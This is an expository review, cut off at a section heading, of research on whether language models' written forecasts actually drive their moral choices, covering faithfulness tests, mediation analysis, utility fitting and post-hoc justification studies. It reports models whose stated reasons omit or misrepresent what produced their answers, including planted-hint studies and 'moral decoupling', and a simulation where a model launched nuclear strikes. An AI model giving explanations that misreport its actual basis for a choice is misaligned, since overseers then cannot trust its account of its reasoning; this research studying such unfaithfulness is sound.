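# Do the Consequences a Language Model Predicts Drive Its Moral Choices?

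## What it means for a predicted consequence to drive a choice

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to continue a piece of writing by training on very large collections of text, and further training teaches them to answer questions and carry out tasks. People ask them ethical questions as well as practical ones. When a model faces an ethical tradeoff, it often writes what each option would probably lead to and then picks one. The prediction therefore appears to have determined the choice, and experiments can test whether it did.

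In an invented case, a doctor has promised a patient the hospital's last course of a scarce drug. Overnight, three more patients come in with the same infection, but at an earlier stage, so each needs only a third of the course. The next delivery is a week away. The doctor describes the situation to a model and asks whether to keep the promise. The model answers that the three would probably recover with the drug, that the first patient would probably hold out until the delivery, and that the doctor should therefore break the promise and treat the three. The word "therefore" implies that the predictions led the model to its advice. Even if the predictions are sound and the advice is good, that may be false, because something else may have led the model to its advice.

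### Three kinds of consequence

Researchers use the word "consequences" for three different things. A *given outcome* is a consequence that the scenario describes. If the doctor had written that all three patients would certainly recover, that would have been a given outcome, and the model would have had nothing to predict. A *forecast* is what the model writes will, or probably will, follow from an option. A *stated forecast* appears in the same response as the choice, as in the answer to the doctor. An *elicited forecast* is one an experimenter gets by asking a separate question, often in a fresh conversation, such as "How likely are these three patients to recover if they get the drug?"

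Asking a model for its forecast is convenient because the forecast can be a number and the experimenter can collect it without mentioning any choice. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a medical decision in another, so that neither answer could influence the other. They warned that a probability collected this way may be "simply an individual text output disconnected from any other output or decision".

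An elicited forecast can differ from a stated one for the same model and case. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about each case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. The cases concerned kidney disease, a party game of hidden roles called Werewolf and the results of survey experiments, so none was a moral dilemma. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case was explained by which piece of reasoning the model had written beforehand. A model might therefore rate the three patients' chances highly in the answer that recommends treating them, and noticeably lower in a fresh conversation. An experimenter who compares the choice with the forecast from the fresh conversation is then using a forecast that was not in the text when the model chose.

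### Stated reasons and faithfulness

A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Earlier models mostly wrote one when the user asked them to think step by step, whereas developers train "reasoning models" to do so. A *post-hoc explanation* is the reasoning a model gives after it has answered. Because each word a model writes depends on the words before it, a chain of thought can influence the answer. A post-hoc explanation cannot, though it may still correctly describe what produced the answer.

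*Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasons reflect what produced the answer. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests for it with two conditions that an experimenter can check from the text alone. First, the reasoning and the answer must support the same position, or the model must openly justify the change. Second, when the experimenter inserts reasoning for the opposite position, the model's further reasoning or its answer must shift. Across twelve open models and seven kinds of task, from mathematics to legal decisions, about half of the outputs failed. Accuracy was a poor guide to which outputs failed, which fits the doctor's case, where a correct forecast of recovery is no evidence that the forecast influenced the choice.

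Omitting a factor is a different fault from misreporting one. In a common test, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the model switches to that answer without mentioning the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such reasoning may only be incomplete. They found that chains of thought that didn't mention the hint could still carry part of its influence to the answer. Similarly, the first patient's likely decline might shape what the model writes to the doctor without being mentioned there.

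Moral reasons are broadly either *consequentialist*, appealing to outcomes ("three people will recover"), or *deontological*, appealing to duties, rights or rules ("you gave your word"). In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons that models gave in 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. They counted saving the most lives and protecting people with more to contribute in future as consequentialist reasons, and equal treatment, obedience to the law and care for the vulnerable as deontological ones. Models tended to give deontological reasons in their chains of thought and consequentialist reasons when explaining a decision afterwards.

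Such labels describe the text but don't show what caused the choice. Some consequentialist reasons also don't involve a prediction. In the car dilemmas, the scenario states how many people die, so a model that cites the larger number is repeating information it was given. But a model that spares a doctor because of the lives she will go on to save is making its own prediction.

### How a forecast and a choice can be connected

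Four causal arrangements could have produced the answer the doctor received. In one, the scenario leads the model to a prediction, and the prediction leads it to a choice. The model reads that the three patients are at an early stage, predicts that they will recover, and recommends treatment for that reason. If it had predicted that treatment would fail, it would have recommended keeping the promise.

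The model may instead choose directly from the scenario, without relying on a forecast. For example, it might choose treatment because the scenario sets three patients against one, whatever their prospects. It still writes a forecast, which may be accurate, but deleting the forecast would not change the choice.

The choice may instead come before the prediction. In that case, the model's internal computation settles on treatment before any reasoning appears, and the model then writes predictions that support treatment. If it had settled on keeping the promise, it would have written that the three could safely wait.

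The forecast and the choice may also share a cause other than the medical facts. Suppose the doctor's message shows that the doctor would like to treat the three, and the model tends to go along with its users. That tendency could make the model more optimistic about treating the three and more likely to recommend it, even if neither the forecast nor the choice affected the other.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, applied this kind of analysis to the instruction, the chain of thought and the answer. They distinguished between reasoning, in which a model draws its answer from the text it has written, and explaining, in which it writes text to fit an answer it already leans towards. They used "common cause" more broadly than it is used above, for any case in which the instruction produces both the chain of thought and the answer, but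 the chain of thought has no effect on the answer. This includes the by-product. They also described "full connection", where the answer depends on both the instruction and the chain of thought, and "isolation", where it depends on neither.

Whether a model's answer depends on its written steps can vary from task to task, even within a single model. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced the written steps of GPT-4, by then an old model, with randomised ones. Its accuracy on multiplication fell from 82 per cent to 4. On addition it fell only from 99.8 per cent to 99.4, so the written steps had little effect there. Because the results differ this much between two kinds of arithmetic, neither can show whether written steps drive a model's answer to a moral question, such as one about a promise.

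Evidence on timing is mixed too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could read a model's decision to call an external tool from its internal activity, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. But *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that when a model reasoned about whether to step in or abstain, its decision became readable only near the end of the chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) likewise reports that, on all but one set of questions, early answers were harder to read in the one reasoning model tested than in ordinary chat models. None of these decisions was a moral one. Even an early decision could rest on a forecast, since the model might have anticipated the outcome without writing it down.

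### Why correlation cannot settle the matter

If a model answers the doctor's question a thousand times, the answers that predict recovery may also be the ones that recommend treatment. All four arrangements could produce a strong correlation like this between forecast and choice. In the by-product case, it would arise if small differences in how the model interprets the scenario shifted the forecast and the choice together.

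*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear conflict, illustrates the difficulty. In one English-language scenario, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet launched a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of runs, but in only 8 per cent of the runs where its reasoning used moral vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish causality, because the model generates the reasoning and the decision together, but they take the strength of the association as a sign that the moral language was not post-hoc justification. The strength of the association does not support that inference, because it would be just as strong if the model had already decided against a strike and then wrote about moral costs to justify the decision.

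An *intervention* distinguishes these arrangements by changing one element while holding the rest fixed. The experimenter leaves the doctor's message unchanged, replaces the prediction of recovery with a prediction of failure, and lets the model finish its answer. The recommendation should become less likely if the prediction was driving the choice, but remain equally likely if the prediction was a by-product, a justification, or an effect of the same cause as the choice.

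The two kinds of evidence can give very different results. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve open models write an intermediate text, such as a checklist, and then a verdict, in tasks where a fixed rule derives the verdict from the text. On fact-checking, the verdict agreed with the model's own checklist about 72 per cent of the time, but only 49 per cent of cases also passed a second test, in which the researchers edited the checklist and the verdict had to follow from the edited version. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) uses the term "causal decoupling" for an answer that does not change after such an edit. In one example, an agent made to start from a denial of human-caused climate change still reached almost the same answer as before. The audit covered only 30 pieces of reasoning, and a model has good reason to correct a false premise about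 well-known facts. A forecast about three patients is less certain, so editing it could affect the answer more.

### Total effect and mediated effect

An intervention can also show how much a forecast affects the choice. Suppose the scenario has two versions. In the favourable version, the three patients came in within hours of falling ill, and the model forecasts that they will recover. In the unfavourable version, they waited for days, and the model forecasts that the drug will probably fail. Neither version states the outcome, so the model has to predict it. An experimenter runs each version many times and counts how often the model recommends breaking the promise. The numbers that follow are invented.

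The chance of breaking the promise is 0.80 with the favourable scenario and 0.30 with the unfavourable one. The *total effect* of the scenario is the difference, 0.50. It combines the effects of everything that changes with the scenario, including the forecast.

To measure how much of the effect passes through the forecast, the experimenter keeps the favourable scenario but replaces the forecast in the model's reasoning with the one from the unfavourable version. The chance of breaking the promise falls from 0.80 to 0.70, so 0.10 of the total effect of 0.50 passes through the forecast. This part is called the *mediated effect*, or indirect effect. The remaining 0.40, from 0.70 down to 0.30, reaches the choice by other routes and is called the direct effect. The two parts add up to the total, a standard result that the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives from the definitions.

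*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) describes a student whose college-readiness score would be 4 without a preparatory course, 9 with it, and 7 if the course somehow left his self-awareness unchanged. The course therefore adds three points directly and two through self-awareness. The 7 belongs to an in-between case that nobody can observe in research on people. With a language model, an experimenter can create the in-between case by pasting in text, but the result is harder to interpret if the model would never have written that text itself.

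Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, tested how a model's accuracy changes when either the question or the reasoning supplied with it is swapped. In one example, they kept the question of whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan but supplied the reasoning for a question about Poseidon and Neptune. On general-knowledge questions like this one, swapping the reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 40 points, and swapping the question lowered it by about 22. On school mathematics, swapping the question had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by 30 points, compared with 21 for swapping the reasoning.

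The split also depends on the direction of the substitution. If the experimenter starts from the unfavourable scenario and inserts the favourable forecast, the chance of breaking the promise might rise from 0.30 to 0.45. The forecast would now account for 0.15 of the 0.50 total, and the other routes for 0.35.

| Invented chance of breaking the promise | Favourable forecast | Unfavourable forecast |
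|---|---|---|
| Favourable scenario | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Unfavourable scenario | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Both splits are valid. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a single answer would exist only if the two routes never interacted, and there is no reason to assume that. Here they do interact, because a hopeful forecast affects the choice more when the rest of the scenario is discouraging.

The 0.40 that bypasses the forecast is a mixture. Part of it may be a reaction to wording, such as the urgency of "within hours", and part may come from the model anticipating an outcome that it never writes down. A small mediated effect therefore means that the written forecast explains little of the difference in choices between the two scenarios, but it doesn't measure the influence of unwritten predictions. The mediated effect will also be small if the model's forecast hardly differs between the scenarios, however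 much weight the model gives to forecasts.

### When a weak effect is a fault

Some models may be right to ignore their forecasts. Suppose a model tells the doctor to keep the promise because a promise to a patient must be kept whatever happens to others, and adds, as information, that the three would probably have recovered. If we replace that prediction with its opposite, the advice stays the same, as it should if the model follows the rule it cites. Someone who finds the rule too rigid disagrees with the model's ethics, but the model's explanation is still faithful.

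A model's explanation is wrong when it gives the forecast as the reason for a choice that the forecast didn't affect. A model can also cite a promise as its reason yet change its advice whenever the forecast changes. An experiment therefore has to record both the reason the model gave and how much the forecast affected the choice. Even then, one unchanged answer proves little, because a model may have two reasons that are each sufficient alone, and removing either one wouldn't change the choice.

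Experiments that vary the outcomes given in the prompt also don't by themselves show that the model's own predictions drive its choices. If the doctor adds that all three patients will die without the drug, and the model switches to treating them, then the stated outcome has changed the choice. But the model may not have used its own forecast, because the doctor had already supplied the outcome. It might also have responded only to the word "die". The experiment measures the total effect of changing the text, and the effect mediated by the model's forecast could be zero even if the total effect is 0.50.

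When stating the consequences doesn't change a model's choice, the reason is just as hard to identify. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave models the same dilemmas with and without a passage stating the consequences, and each model made the same decision both times in 73 to 97 per cent of them. The paper concludes that the decisions depend mostly on the dilemma alone. The models may have given outcomes little weight, or they may have already worked out the consequences from the dilemma, so the passage added nothing new.

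## The view that models choose by the outcomes they expect

One view is that capable models facing a dilemma estimate what each option will lead to, judge how good or bad those results would be, and pick the option with the best prospects. Decision theory supplies a test for this kind of weighing that needs only a record of choices, so researchers can apply it even when a model writes no reasoning.

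### Working out utilities from choices

A *utility* is a number that represents how much a chooser values an outcome. Nobody can observe it directly, so in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred it from choices. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed these in pairs to 23 models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because some models favour one letter when they have no clear preference.

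They then searched for the utilities that best reproduced the choices. In their statistical model, called a Thurstonian model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for choices that differ from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have averages of 0.9 and 0.3 and variances of 0.5 each, the formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should choose the better outcome about 73 per cent of the time.

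Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had held back from the fitting. In the version of their paper presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's choices on these pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Smaller models' choices were less predictable and formed cycles more often.

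A model needs a stable ranking of outcomes to choose by the outcomes it expects, but having one doesn't show that it chooses this way. The prompt supplies the kayak and the fall in poverty, so the model doesn't have to predict any outcomes. The question also covers only states of the world, not what anyone does to bring them about. A model that would never advise the doctor to break a promise could still prefer the world in which three patients recover to the alternative.

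### Gambles and the expected utility property

A chooser who weighs expected outcomes should value a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. This is the *expected utility property*, written U(L) = Σ p(o) × U(o), where L is the gamble, or lottery, and the sum runs over its possible outcomes o.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's choices imply a utility of 0.9 for the recovery of the doctor's three patients and −0.6 for their failure to recover. A gamble with an 80 per cent chance of recovery should then be worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.60. The experimenter adds the gamble to the list of options and fits a utility for it from the model's choices, as for any other outcome. If the fitted value is 0.55, the error is only 0.05. If it is 0.10, the model's choices don't reflect the probabilities well.

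In that example the prompt states the probability, so it is a *standard lottery*. The paper's own example is an even chance of $100 or nothing. In an *implicit lottery*, the prompt describes an uncertain event and the model must estimate the probability. "The three patients receive the drug at an early stage of infection" would be an implicit lottery. A model that puts the chance of recovery at 80 per cent should value it at 0.60, and one that puts it at 40 per cent should value it at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = 0. Implicit lotteries are the more important test here because the correct value depends on a forecast, as it does in most real moral choices.

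More capable models had smaller errors on both kinds of lottery. Mazeika and colleagues report that a model's error correlated with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at −0.87 for standard lotteries and −0.68 for implicit ones. In one of their examples, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" came close to the probability-weighted average for the individual candidates.

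The implicit-lottery result is the paper's best evidence that models use forecasts when they choose, but it has another possible explanation. If a model assigns similar utilities to all the likely Democratic candidates, say between 0.4 and 0.6, then their weighted average falls in that range whatever the probabilities are. The model could assign 0.5 to a Democratic win because of the party, without estimating any candidate's chances. A stronger test would change the facts that affect the probabilities, keep the outcomes the same, and check whether the utility of the lottery changed by the amount expected from the new probabilities.

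In later work on standard lotteries, *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) offered a small open model, Qwen3-4B, choices between a sure sum and a gamble. With reasoning turned on, the model switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more on average. For example, a 10 per cent chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, which is more than a certain $5. The gambles involved money and stated odds, so the result shows that a model can weigh probabilities it has been given.

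### Means, ends and free choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models show *instrumentality*, which means valuing some things for what they lead to, as people do. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. For example, one starting state might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other only 20 per cent. If a model values the starting states only for the endings they lead to, the difference between their utilities should be half the difference between the utilities of the endings, since 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

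The utilities of more capable models fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made promotion less likely after hard work. This comparison shows that not just any set of utilities would have fitted. Still, a model's utilities would look much the same if it rated hard work and promotion highly for separate reasons, perhaps because people praise both in its training text.

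Models also answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option that had the highest utility for them more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Utilities inferred from one-letter answers therefore also help predict answers in ordinary sentences, though even the largest models often named something else.

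### Replications and criticism

*Utility Engineering* mainly asked models what they prefer, and its strongest models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models carry out whatever they chose, such as answering one of two questions or starting one of two pieces of professional work. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. However, the study only tested preferences between tasks and included no moral choices or gambles.

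In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) recovered coherent rankings of outcomes from seven newer models, with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent on held-back pairs. Many of the outcomes concerned lives saved in different countries or religious groups. They then tested whether the rankings affected the models' work. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and the prompt said that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared entries written for outcomes the model ranked high with those written for outcomes it ranked low. The high-ranked side won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, because entries written when the model was urged to do well beat entries written without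 that urging 76.8 per cent of the time.

This counts against the view, since a model that acts on expected outcomes would seem to have reason to write better when more lives depend on winning. But choosing an outcome and writing a good essay are different behaviours, and a model may not expect the quality of its essay to change what a fictional sponsor does. However, entries whose victory would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, so the models may have reacted to the topic without weighing the harm.

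Other critics dispute that models' preferences are coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the original outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. A model that chooses by outcomes should pick an outcome at least as often when it improves. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often the model's rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell from one step to the next one up. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed this test 41.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent.

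Under this strict criterion, a single dip from 0.50 to 0.48 fails the whole ladder, so these pass rates are compatible with choices that mostly follow the outcomes. The comparison between the two models weakens the view more, because the case for it rests on coherence rising with capability, and here the more capable model was less coherent. Replications so far support the claim that models rank outcomes in a fairly orderly way, but they give much less support to the claim that models act on that ranking. The studies by Wang, by Zhou and by Ajayi did not repeat the lottery tests.

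### Moral judgments that go with outcomes

Two studies deal more directly with ethics. In one, Tak and colleagues gave several small open models short descriptions of cruelty, cheating and offences against purity. One described a man who cooks and eats his dog after a car kills it. In separate prompts, the models rated how far they agreed that the act was wrong, deserved punishment, caused harm and had bad consequences. In every model family, acts with higher ratings for harm and bad consequences also had higher ratings for wrongness and punishment.

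This is only an association. A model may rate the harm as high because it has already classified the act as wrong, or a general impression of badness may raise all four ratings. When the researchers induced disgust in the models, condemnation rose overall, although disgust gives no information about consequences. Unless disgust also made the acts seem more harmful, something besides expected harm affected the judgments.

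In the other study, *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared the models' answers with those of human participants. Models and people agreed when one patient was better on every count. In contested cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant. People gave more weight to obesity and time spent on the waiting list.

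That preference for results is what we would expect if the view were right. This finding is also an association, because the two patients in the contested cases differed in several respects at once, and the researchers inferred the weights from the pattern of choices. The patient's profile also stated the years gained, so the model did not have to predict them.

Another of the study's experiments gives this view less support. When two patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependants, as most people did, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people may have been considering the effects on the family. The scenario doesn't state those effects, so a model would have to predict them. Some of these older models may therefore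 have given weight to stated outcomes while neglecting those they had to predict.

### When a forecast is too hard to make without writing

None of this evidence shows a *written* forecast affecting a choice, but a theoretical argument suggests that in some cases it must. A model can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before producing its next word. If working out an outcome takes more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results and build on them, as a person does with long multiplication on paper. If the model's choice then changes reliably with the outcome, information about the outcome must have reached the choice through the text, though not necessarily through the sentence that announces the forecast.

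The argument would explain why GPT-4, in the arithmetic experiments by Fu, Bao and colleagues, needed its written steps for multiplication but not for addition. A moral question can be as demanding as the multiplication. The doctor might ask which of two rationing plans would save more of forty patients. The patients are at different stages of infection, may infect one another, and are waiting for deliveries of uncertain size. If a model's advice matches the right answer across many versions of that problem, the model is almost certainly using the steps it writes.

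However, the argument assumes that the model's advice depends on the result of the calculation. A model that can't complete the calculation, or doesn't attempt it, can still recommend treating the sickest first and add a forecast that sounds reasonable. When the problem is hard, a model must write out a forecast to choose well by outcomes, but it may choose on some other basis.

The argument doesn't apply to most textbook dilemmas, because they state the outcomes. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. A model has nothing to forecast, and it can compare five deaths with one without writing anything. The same is true of the self-driving-car dilemmas and of the years gained in the kidney cases. The doctor's original question requires a forecast, but an easy one, since patients treated early usually recover. The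 models in *Utility Engineering* answered with a single letter, so if they estimated chances in the implicit lotteries, they did so without writing. As models improve, they can probably make a wider range of forecasts this way.

Experiments that switch reasoning on or off provide only indirect evidence about the argument. Reasoning raised the pass rates that Ajayi and colleagues measured, but their comparisons supplied the outcomes, so better forecasting can't explain the improvement. Tak and colleagues came closer to testing whether influence on a model's choices passes through its reasoning. They used *activation steering*, which adds a direction to a model's internal activity, to induce emotions in Qwen3-4B, either throughout its response or only while it reasoned. Its choices between gambles shifted in broadly similar ways in both conditions, and the researchers infer that much of the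 emotions' influence passed through the reasoning. Some of that influence may have reached the final answer through altered internal activity left over from the reasoning, rather than through the written words.

### What the view predicts

The forecast that drives the choice could be the one the model writes, or one it makes internally and need not write. These two versions of the view imply the same results for most experiments, but sharply different results when an experimenter rewrites the written forecast.

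| Intervention | If the written forecast drives the choice | If an unwritten forecast drives the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Make an option's given outcome much worse | The model chooses that option less often | The same |
| Change facts that make a good result less likely, without stating the result | The forecast falls, and the choice follows | The same |
| Ask for a forecast in a separate conversation | It roughly matches the choice | The same |
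| Replace the forecast in the model's reasoning | The choice follows the new forecast | The choice mostly stays as it was |
| Reword the scenario but keep the prospects equal | The choice stays the same | The same |
| Use prompts, training or internal edits to make the model more hopeful about an option | The model chooses it more often, provided the written forecast changes | The model chooses it more often, even if the written forecast doesn't change |

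Both versions also predict how much the forecast must change to alter the model's advice. With the invented utilities above, breaking the promise has an expected utility of 0.9*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*), or 1.5*p* − 0.6, where *p* is the chance that the three patients recover. If keeping the promise has a utility of 0.3, the two options are equal at *p* = 0.6. Lowering the forecast from 90 to 70 per cent should therefore leave the advice almost unchanged, but lowering it from 70 to 50 per cent should usually reverse the advice. An experimenter who makes only the first change could wrongly conclude that the model's forecasts don't affect its advice.

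## The view that forecasts are written to justify a choice

A second view is that the model first decides to recommend treating the three patients and then predicts their recovery to justify that advice. Psychologists proposed this account of human moral reasoning long before anyone applied it to language models, and one of their experiments shows what good evidence for it would look like.

### People who fit the facts to the verdict

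In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that moral reasoning is "usually a post hoc construction", which people produce after reaching a judgment. Fine's *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* summarises the theory as holding that judgments normally come from automatic intuitions, and that private reasoning, if it happens at all, is biased and post hoc. Reasoning can be biased without being post hoc, since someone who leans strongly towards one answer can still reach it by reasoning.

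Haidt's claim covers all moral reasons. Liu and Ditto (2013) looked specifically at forecasts, in studies that Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. Liu and Ditto asked more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education in high schools. Participants rated how right or wrong each policy was, regardless of its consequences, and then answered factual questions, such as how well the death penalty deters crime. The more wrong people thought a policy was, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected from it.

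The same thing happened with a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save the others is to push a large man onto the tracks. People who thought pushing him was inherently wrong also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley and expected him to suffer more pain.

These correlations could simply mean that people condemn whatever they expect to turn out badly. To test whether moral arguments can also change what people expect, Liu and Ditto had participants read an essay for or against the death penalty that made only deontological arguments and never mentioned consequences. Those who read the essay against it believed more strongly than before that the death penalty is wrong, and also that it kills innocent people and fails to prevent crime. Those who read the essay supporting it moved the other way.

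Liu and colleagues explain this as a search for coherence. Beliefs about facts are easier to change than gut moral reactions, so people adjust those beliefs until the act that feels right also seems to work best. The experiment doesn't quite prove this explanation, because an essay could also lower both ratings at once by making readers think worse of the death penalty in general. But it does show that forecasts can change for reasons unrelated to the facts they are about.

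### Why a model might do the same

Training could make a model behave like this even if it feels no discomfort about mixed verdicts. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that developers train models on ratings of their answers, and that answers appealing to rights, universal principles and the reduction of harm earn high ratings. A model can therefore learn to produce good-sounding justifications without using them to decide. It could learn to produce forecasts in a similar way. People who recommend a course of action usually predict that it will go well, so a model trained on a lot of such writing might learn to add a hopeful prediction to whatever it recommends.

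*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known demonstration that a chain of thought can leave out what influenced the answer. Kasat and colleagues summarise it as showing that the models wrote fluent justifications that did not match the features of the prompt that led to their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to two models trained to reason, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Such omissions are consistent with the justification view but, as with the planted hints described earlier, the reasons the models did write may still have affected their answers.

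### Reasons given before and after the choice

If models tailor their reasons to a choice, the reasons they give afterwards might differ from those they give beforehand. In the self-driving-car dilemmas described earlier, Samway and colleagues told models either to reason and then decide, or to decide and then explain. Another model sorted the reasons into eight consequentialist types and eight deontological ones. Averaged over all the models, about 53 per cent of the reasons were consequentialist when the reasoning came first, and about 62 per cent when it came second. Deontological reasons were therefore more common in the chains of thought than in the later explanations, but the chains of thought were still split almost evenly between the two kinds.

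The order of reasoning and deciding also changed the choices. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. Because the two sets of reasons partly belong to different decisions, comparing them is a poor test of whether models redescribe the *same* decision afterwards. The difference in scores also suggests that reasoning first had some effect on the choices, although the instruction to think step by step could have contributed.

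Oddly, models that reasoned first saved more lives but cited outcomes less. One explanation is that appeals to equality can also favour the larger group, because if every life counts the same, five lives count for more than one. Models that cited equal treatment more often also saved the larger group more often.

Samway and colleagues suggest that a model made to decide before giving reasons relies on associations it learned in training, such as those with age or occupation, and then uses outcomes to justify its decision. For example, a model might spare a doctor because of her profession and then write about the patients she will go on to treat. That forecast would be written to justify a choice, but the study didn't test for this. Outcome-based reasons also don't appear mainly after a decision. In five of the six pairs they compared, a model trained to reason used a larger share of consequentialist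 reasons in its chain of thought than its ordinary counterpart did.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning switched on and off. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode. Each response included a verdict on whether the act was permissible and the ethical framework behind it, chosen from six options such as "utilitarian" and "deontological".

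| Model | Verdicts that changed with reasoning on | Framework labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

Much of the gap in the table could be ordinary variation, even though the justification appears to change while the choice stays the same. A label with six options has more ways to change than a verdict with two, and the labels were also less stable. When Madur repeated a scenario in the same mode, the label varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, and the verdict in at most 7. The response format also asked for the verdict before the label, so the label described a verdict already given, whether or not the model had reasoned first.

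The verdicts themselves are better evidence for the view. In at least 91 per cent of scenarios, a model reached the same verdict with its reasoning turned off, or at the lowest available setting for Gemini. Those verdicts evidently did not require a written forecast. However, many of the scenarios were textbook dilemmas, where the outcomes are given and the usual answers appear throughout the training text.

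Written reasoning may matter more in contested cases. With reasoning off, the five models disagreed on 21 scenarios. On these scenarios, the average number of model pairs that agreed, out of ten, was 5.4 without reasoning and 6.7 with it. Madur treats this difference as only suggestive because it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Justifications that don't fit the choice

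Kasat and colleagues compared what models said with what they chose. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including one about breaking a promise, and had other models score the replies on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which range from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86 per cent of the replies scored in the top two stages, whereas human reasoning most often falls in the fourth, which centres on rules and social order.

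The researchers also gave each chosen action a stage. The stages of the reasons and actions mostly went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models regularly used principled language from the top two stages to explain choices that the researchers placed in the third or fourth. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps, and two large models trained to reason had the smallest. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and suspect that training teaches models the language of moral principle separately from how they decide.

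An action probably has no stage at all. Kohlberg designed his scale to classify reasons, and people can defend the same act with reasons from several stages. A model could tell the doctor to keep the promise because hospital rules require it, or because no patient could trust a doctor who treats promises as provisional. The advice is the same in both cases, so a mismatch between the stage of a reason and the stage of an action may come from how the researchers scored the action.

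Even a real mismatch would be hard for the justification view to explain, because a reason written to support a choice should support it. If a model writes the same elevated prose whichever option it picks, the prose probably isn't driving the choice, but the model isn't tailoring it to the choice either, which is closer to the by-product case. Kasat and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence can't establish the mechanism.

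### Influences that models deny

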